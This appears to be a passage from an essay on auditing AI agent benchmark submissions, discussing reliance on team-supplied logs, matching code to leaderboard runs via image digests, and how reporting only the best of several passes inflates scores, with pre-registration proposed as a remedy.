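The record has no field for whether Heron is a purpose-built agent or a general assistant, because the entries on the harness, outside knowledge and development already contain the relevant facts.

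An answer checked against logs is only as reliable as the logs, which the submitting team usually produces. The code also needs to match the run. Famou-Agent's defenders could argue that the public repository contained a different version from the one on the leaderboard. The image digest would settle this if the maintainers had received the image and the logs recorded the same digest.

Submitted logs and code don't reveal runs that a team leaves out. Suppose an agent's medal rate varies between passes with a standard deviation of four points. A team that ran five passes and reported only the best would raise its score by about 4.7 points on average, roughly one Lite competition, even if every file it submitted was genuine. Maintainers could make this selective reporting harder by asking teams to register each pass before starting it and to account for any they didn't finish.
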